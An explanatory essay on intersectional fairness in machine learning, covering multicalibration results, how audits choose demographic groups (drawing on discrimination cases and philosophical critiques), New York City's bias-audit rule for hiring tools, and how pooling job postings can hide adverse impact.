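A well-trained model may already be close to multicalibrated. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. The table shows the largest calibration error in any group on MEPS, a survey of medical care in the United States. Isotonic regression, an older method, fits one rising curve from predictions to actual rates for all groups together.

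| Model | Standard training | After patching | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

Patching greatly improved naive Bayes, a simple method known for overconfident predictions, but isotonic regression did almost as well. Patching did not improve the other three models, and it lowered the neural network's accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. The patched results are identical for every model, probably because the best setting used all the training data for patching, leaving none to train the original model. The game-based algorithms of Haghtalab and colleagues did somewhat better for the neural network, at 0.076, but the difference was within the variation between data splits.

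Patching helped more on other datasets. On US mortgage applications, it lowered the largest group error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for the neural network, random forest and logistic regression, though it also lowered the neural network's accuracy by about two points. It reduced one model's largest group error from 0.07 to 0.02 on medical images, and another's from 0.060 to 0.043 on online comments, where isotonic regression did better, at 0.032. Hansen and colleagues also found that the algorithms were very sensitive to their settings and worked best with plenty of data. A developer should therefore measure each group's calibration first and try isotonic regression before patching. The study had at most 20 groups per dataset, so it provides little evidence about rare intersections, where a model that is well calibrated overall is most likely to fail.

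*MCGrad* (2025) adapts multicalibration to web-scale systems, and Meta uses it in hundreds of models. The method adds the current prediction to the features and trains decision trees to correct the remaining errors. A tree can split on age, sex and the prediction together. For example, it can detect that predictions near 60% are too low for older women, even if nobody has named that group. The method can only detect groups that its features describe and that have enough members to justify a split.

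## Which groups should count

All of these methods start from attributes that somebody has chosen to record, and that choice affects the result. In the bank example, dividing women by age changed which classifiers were dominated. Optimisation cannot justify a list of groups, because comparing two classifiers by group risk or disparity already requires a list.

### Black women and the General Motors case

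In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a US district court had to decide whether Black women counted as a group. Five Black women had sued the company over its seniority-based layoffs. According to Crenshaw (1989), *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a later recession.

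The court was willing to hear a claim of "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination, because General Motors had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race suit against the company, but they objected that their claim was not purely about race.

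The judge feared a multiplication of protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The number of groups does grow that way, but Crenshaw points out that courts did not raise this worry when white men sued for reverse discrimination. A white man's claim also combines race and sex, since he does not allege that the employer mistreats white women or Black men. She found no case in which a court rejected such a claim for combining the two. Some courts had also accepted that federal employment law protects Black women as a distinct group.

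In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, using a narrow group weakened the plaintiff's case. The court refused to let Moore, a Black woman who had missed promotion, represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She therefore had to rely on statistics about Black women alone. The court reasoned that promoting two of them to supervisor would have brought their number up to the expected level, and a shortfall of two people proves little. Figures for all women, who held between 1.8% and 6.6% of supervisory jobs, would have made her case much stronger.

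Crenshaw acknowledges that the two complaints can look inconsistent, since one is that courts fail to treat Black women separately and the other is that they do. She answers by comparing discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where the cars that cause an accident can come from any direction or from several at once. Black women sometimes face the same discrimination as white women, sometimes the same as Black men, sometimes both together, and sometimes a kind specific to them. An audit that reports only marginal groups would miss the problem at General Motors, and one that reports only intersectional groups could miss the problem at Hughes.

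### Where to stop dividing

If Black women count as a group, the same reasoning seems to apply to older Black women, and then to older Black women with disabilities. Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that small groups make it hard to verify fairness, for moral as well as statistical reasons. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, presents the choice of groups as a dilemma. Taken together, the problem has four steps:

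1. A group that seems fairly treated can contain a smaller group that suffers an injustice.
2. This remains possible after every division, so there is always a reason to divide again.
3. Beyond some point, the groups are too small to measure.
4. Statistics can locate that point but cannot show that the groups beyond it matter less.

Any list of groups therefore either includes some whose treatment nobody can verify or leaves some out for non-statistical reasons. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, also see no clear point at which to stop dividing people into smaller groups.

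Coarse groups hide differences, which may or may not be unjust. *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal* (Gasdaglis and Madva) gives US pay figures for 2013. White women earned 78% as much as white men, Black men 75% and Black women 64%. Subtracting both shortfalls from white men's pay would predict 53% for Black women, so the two disadvantages do not add up. The paper also cites an experiment in which people suggested starting salaries for job applicants. They suggested a higher salary for the straight white man than for the straight Black man or the gay white man, but not a higher one than for the gay Black man. Averages by race or by sexuality alone would blur this pattern, much as approval rates by sex or by age alone did when a bank approved only younger men and older women.

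But a difference between groups is not necessarily unjust. Kong imagines a company whose hiring model learns from 25 years of applications. Asian women were rarely promoted there, and many left. Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees mostly did well, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees mostly did not. The model therefore gives low scores to both Asian women and the second group of men. Kong asks whether those men also need protection or whether their record is a coincidence. The first step of the argument is therefore true only as a claim about what may be hidden, and someone still has to judge whether each difference found is unjust.

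Gasdaglis and Madva think the endless division of groups into smaller ones is a serious problem for anyone who treats intersectionality as a general theory of what social groups are. They instead treat intersectionality as a rule for inquiry, under which people investigate as if any category might change the meaning of any other, then use evidence to decide which categories are useful in a particular case. On this view, an auditor who stops at sex and race has made no mistake in principle, provided she is ready to divide further when there is reason to. This removes the regress, but she still needs a way to choose which groups to put in this year's report.

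Kong raises two practical difficulties with measuring small groups, which are the number of groups and the shortage of data. The number of groups is less of an obstacle now that Němeček and colleagues have trained classifiers under limits on 56 million groups. Data is still scarce, but rates estimated from a sample are not the only evidence. For example, General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, which could be established without a confidence interval. An auditor can also run a system on extra test cases from a small group. This is easy for a program that analyses photographs but much harder for a lender, who doesn't know whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

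Himmelreich and colleagues sketch a way to choose which groups count using simple hypothesis testing, and assess it against a set of requirements. Kearns and colleagues limit their guarantees to large groups that a simple rule can describe. Kong objects that leaving out "statistically meaningless" groups is another form of fairness gerrymandering, because a group may be rare in the data due to the oppression it suffers.

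The objection is right about what such a limit can justify, but it is less fair to the people who propose one. They can restrict a guarantee to large groups because the data cannot support more, without believing that small groups deserve less. The mistake comes later, if a bank reports finding no disparity and readers assume that this covers groups it could not test.

### Whether parity is the right aim

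Most computer science papers take intersectional fairness to mean equal rates across combinations of attributes. Kong argues that this misreads intersectionality, which concerns how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together. This objection would apply even if every group were large. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) takes up the same criticism.

One of Kong's examples is software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In tests of three commercial systems, error rates ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for women with darker skin and were below 1% for men with lighter skin. Adding "Black women" to a list of protected groups shows the gap but not how it arose. Kong traces it to datasets with few pictures of Black women, to the underpaid workers who collect the pictures, and to companies that employ few Black women as developers, and equalising the error rates would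 change none of these.

Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a field in which very few Black women hold doctorates. Admitting a third of each group would mean ten white men and one Black woman, which would reproduce the existing imbalance. Kong suggests that admitting two or even all three of the women might be fairer. Similarly, equal approval rates for loans do not correct the underlying inequality of wealth. US mortgage lenders refused Black applicants 18.4% of the time in 2017, compared with 8.8% for white applicants.

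Defenders of parity can reply that Foulds and colleagues, whom Kong criticises, also begin from interlocking systems of power and offer their measure as a way to apply that idea to algorithms. A measure can also reveal the effects of oppression without defining it, and Kong's own case against the photograph software starts from error rates for four intersectional groups. Kong accepts that equalising rates across such groups is a step forward, so the dispute is mainly about whether it is enough.

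The admissions example also leaves the choice of groups open. A programme that wants to favour applicants whom the field has excluded must still decide who they are, and might consider poor white applicants or Black men. But Kong's argument changes the purpose of an audit. If the aim is to find and remove the causes of a disadvantage, the audit should include a group when examining it could reveal such a cause, even if nobody intends to equalise that group's rates.

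### Five grounds for choosing groups

Kong's imaginary company is a useful test of the rules an auditor might follow. The table shows how each rule would treat the two groups with low scores.

| Ground for inclusion | Asian women | Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Included if the law recognises combinations | University location gives no ground |
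| History of disadvantage | Included | No clear ground to separate them from other Asian men |
| Causal relevance | Included if race and sex affect the score | Included if citizenship and university affect the score |
| Measurability | Included if there are enough records | Included if there are enough records |
| Wishes of those affected | Included if they ask | Included if they ask |

Using the law's list of protected attributes has the advantage that the company does not choose the list itself. But the law can be slow to add groups, and Kong notes that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is relatively new. *DeGraffenreid* also shows that a list of protected attributes is not enough, because the court accepted both race and sex as grounds for a claim but rejected their combination.

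Wu and colleagues favour definitions of fairness tailored to a specific problem and justified by its history. They suggest that a university in the American South that discriminated against Black students until the 1970s should use a different model from a historically Black college. This approach explains why some differences matter more than others, and it would distinguish between the two groups in Kong's example. It works less well for forms of disadvantage that are new or undocumented.

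An attribute is causally relevant if it helps to produce the decision. Testing for this can filter out coincidences, but on its own it includes too much, since a model may actually use the location of someone's university. It can also include too little if the auditor stops at the immediate cause. In the General Motors layoffs, that cause was length of service, and an auditor would find the role of race and sex only by asking why no Black woman had long service.

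Counting only the groups that can be measured is the easiest rule to apply, but it is the hardest to defend as a reason for leaving people out. An employer that has kept a group out will have few records of it. Some groups have no records because the system has no category for them. Kong describes airport body scanners whose operators must press a button for "male" or "female" before each scan. A nonbinary traveller may trigger an alarm whichever button is pressed, but comparing false-alarm rates by recorded gender could not show this.

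Kong would also involve the people affected. For a tool that predicts reoffending, that means defendants and prisoners as well as judges, lawyers, police and social workers. They may know of harms that no dataset records. But they will not always agree, and a small or unorganised group may have no representative. Gasdaglis and Madva also stress deference to members of oppressed groups, but note that Black feminist thought is not uniform.

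These grounds answer different questions, so an auditor does not have to pick only one. The law can set a minimum list, and history and consultation can add to it. Causal evidence helps show whether a gap reflects a wrong and what would correct it. The auditor should then decide how to examine each group based on what can be measured, using statistics where there is enough data and otherwise reviewing individual cases and how the system works.

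### New York City's rule

New York City has set by regulation which groups count in bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an independent auditor to calculate selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by their combination, but does not require rates by age or disability. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 intersectional groups.

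The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an *impact ratio*. Under a federal guideline, the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The city requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The department added this exception after public comments on an earlier draft. The published summary must still explain why the auditor left the group out and give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

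The department's first worked example, with 2,571 applicants, shows what is at stake.

| Comparison | Lowest impact ratio | Group |
|---|---|---|
| By sex | 0.979 | Women |
| By race or ethnicity | 0.84 | Black applicants |
| By both | 0.789 | Native American women |
| By both, without groups under 2% | 0.806 | Black men |

The only ratio below 0.8 belongs to 17 Native American women, of whom the employer selected seven. They are 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could leave them out. Selecting one more of them would have raised their ratio to 0.90, which supports leaving them out. But selecting one fewer of the 226 Black men would have lowered that group's ratio to 0.797, so a single decision can also move a much larger group below 0.8.

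The example also contains an error. It lists a selection rate of 50% for Hispanic applicants as a whole, but 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women. The overall rate should be a weighted average of the rates for men and women, and no average of those two figures can be 50%.

A percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small to measure. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, although the margin of error for its selection rate would be at most 2.2 percentage points. In the department's second example, which has 168 applicants, a group of four men is 2.4% of the data and must be included. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, their rate would have been 100% and every other group's ratio would have fallen by a quarter. A minimum number of people,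 or a published margin of error, would work better.

The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) lists the rule as adopted, with effect from 5 July 2023. The rule applies only when an employer relies on a tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the score the same weight as an interview, and lets neither overrule the other, does not have to publish an audit under the rule.

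### Splitting by job as well as by person

The city's rule lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool, and it does not require separate results for each job. A study of real hiring decisions suggests that this can hide a great deal. The researchers, who described the study in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* in May 2026, followed 3.4 million people who made 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers that all used screening software from one vendor.

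The researchers found no adverse impact when they pooled all the recommendations, but they found it in many positions when they applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately. About 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to a position where the software recommended their group at less than 80% of the rate of the most recommended group. If the software had recommended Black and Asian candidates at the same rate as the most recommended group, 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

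Pooling can hide this. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for warehouse jobs, and another 1,000 of each apply for finance jobs.

| Recommended | Warehouse | Finance | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| White applicants | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Lower rate divided by higher | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

This has the same structure as the bank that approved only younger men and older women, with job in place of age. The people in each racial group are the same in every column, so dividing them by sex or age would not reveal the problem if the pattern did not vary with sex or age. An auditor therefore has to choose which decisions to group together as well as which people.

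Many people who applied to the flagged positions would have had the same result anyway, so the percentages do not mean that the software wrongly rejected 26% of Black applicants. A posting with few Black applicants can also fall below 80% by chance. Still, pooling is hard to defend here, because someone who wants a job in finance gains nothing from a high recommendation rate for warehouse jobs.

The researchers' account gives results by race but not by race and sex together, so it is evidence about dividing applications by job, not about intersectional groups. Dividing them by both job and intersectional group would make data scarce again, even in a study of this size. The average posting drew about 2,350 applications, so a group that made up 1% of applicants would have about 24 members per posting.
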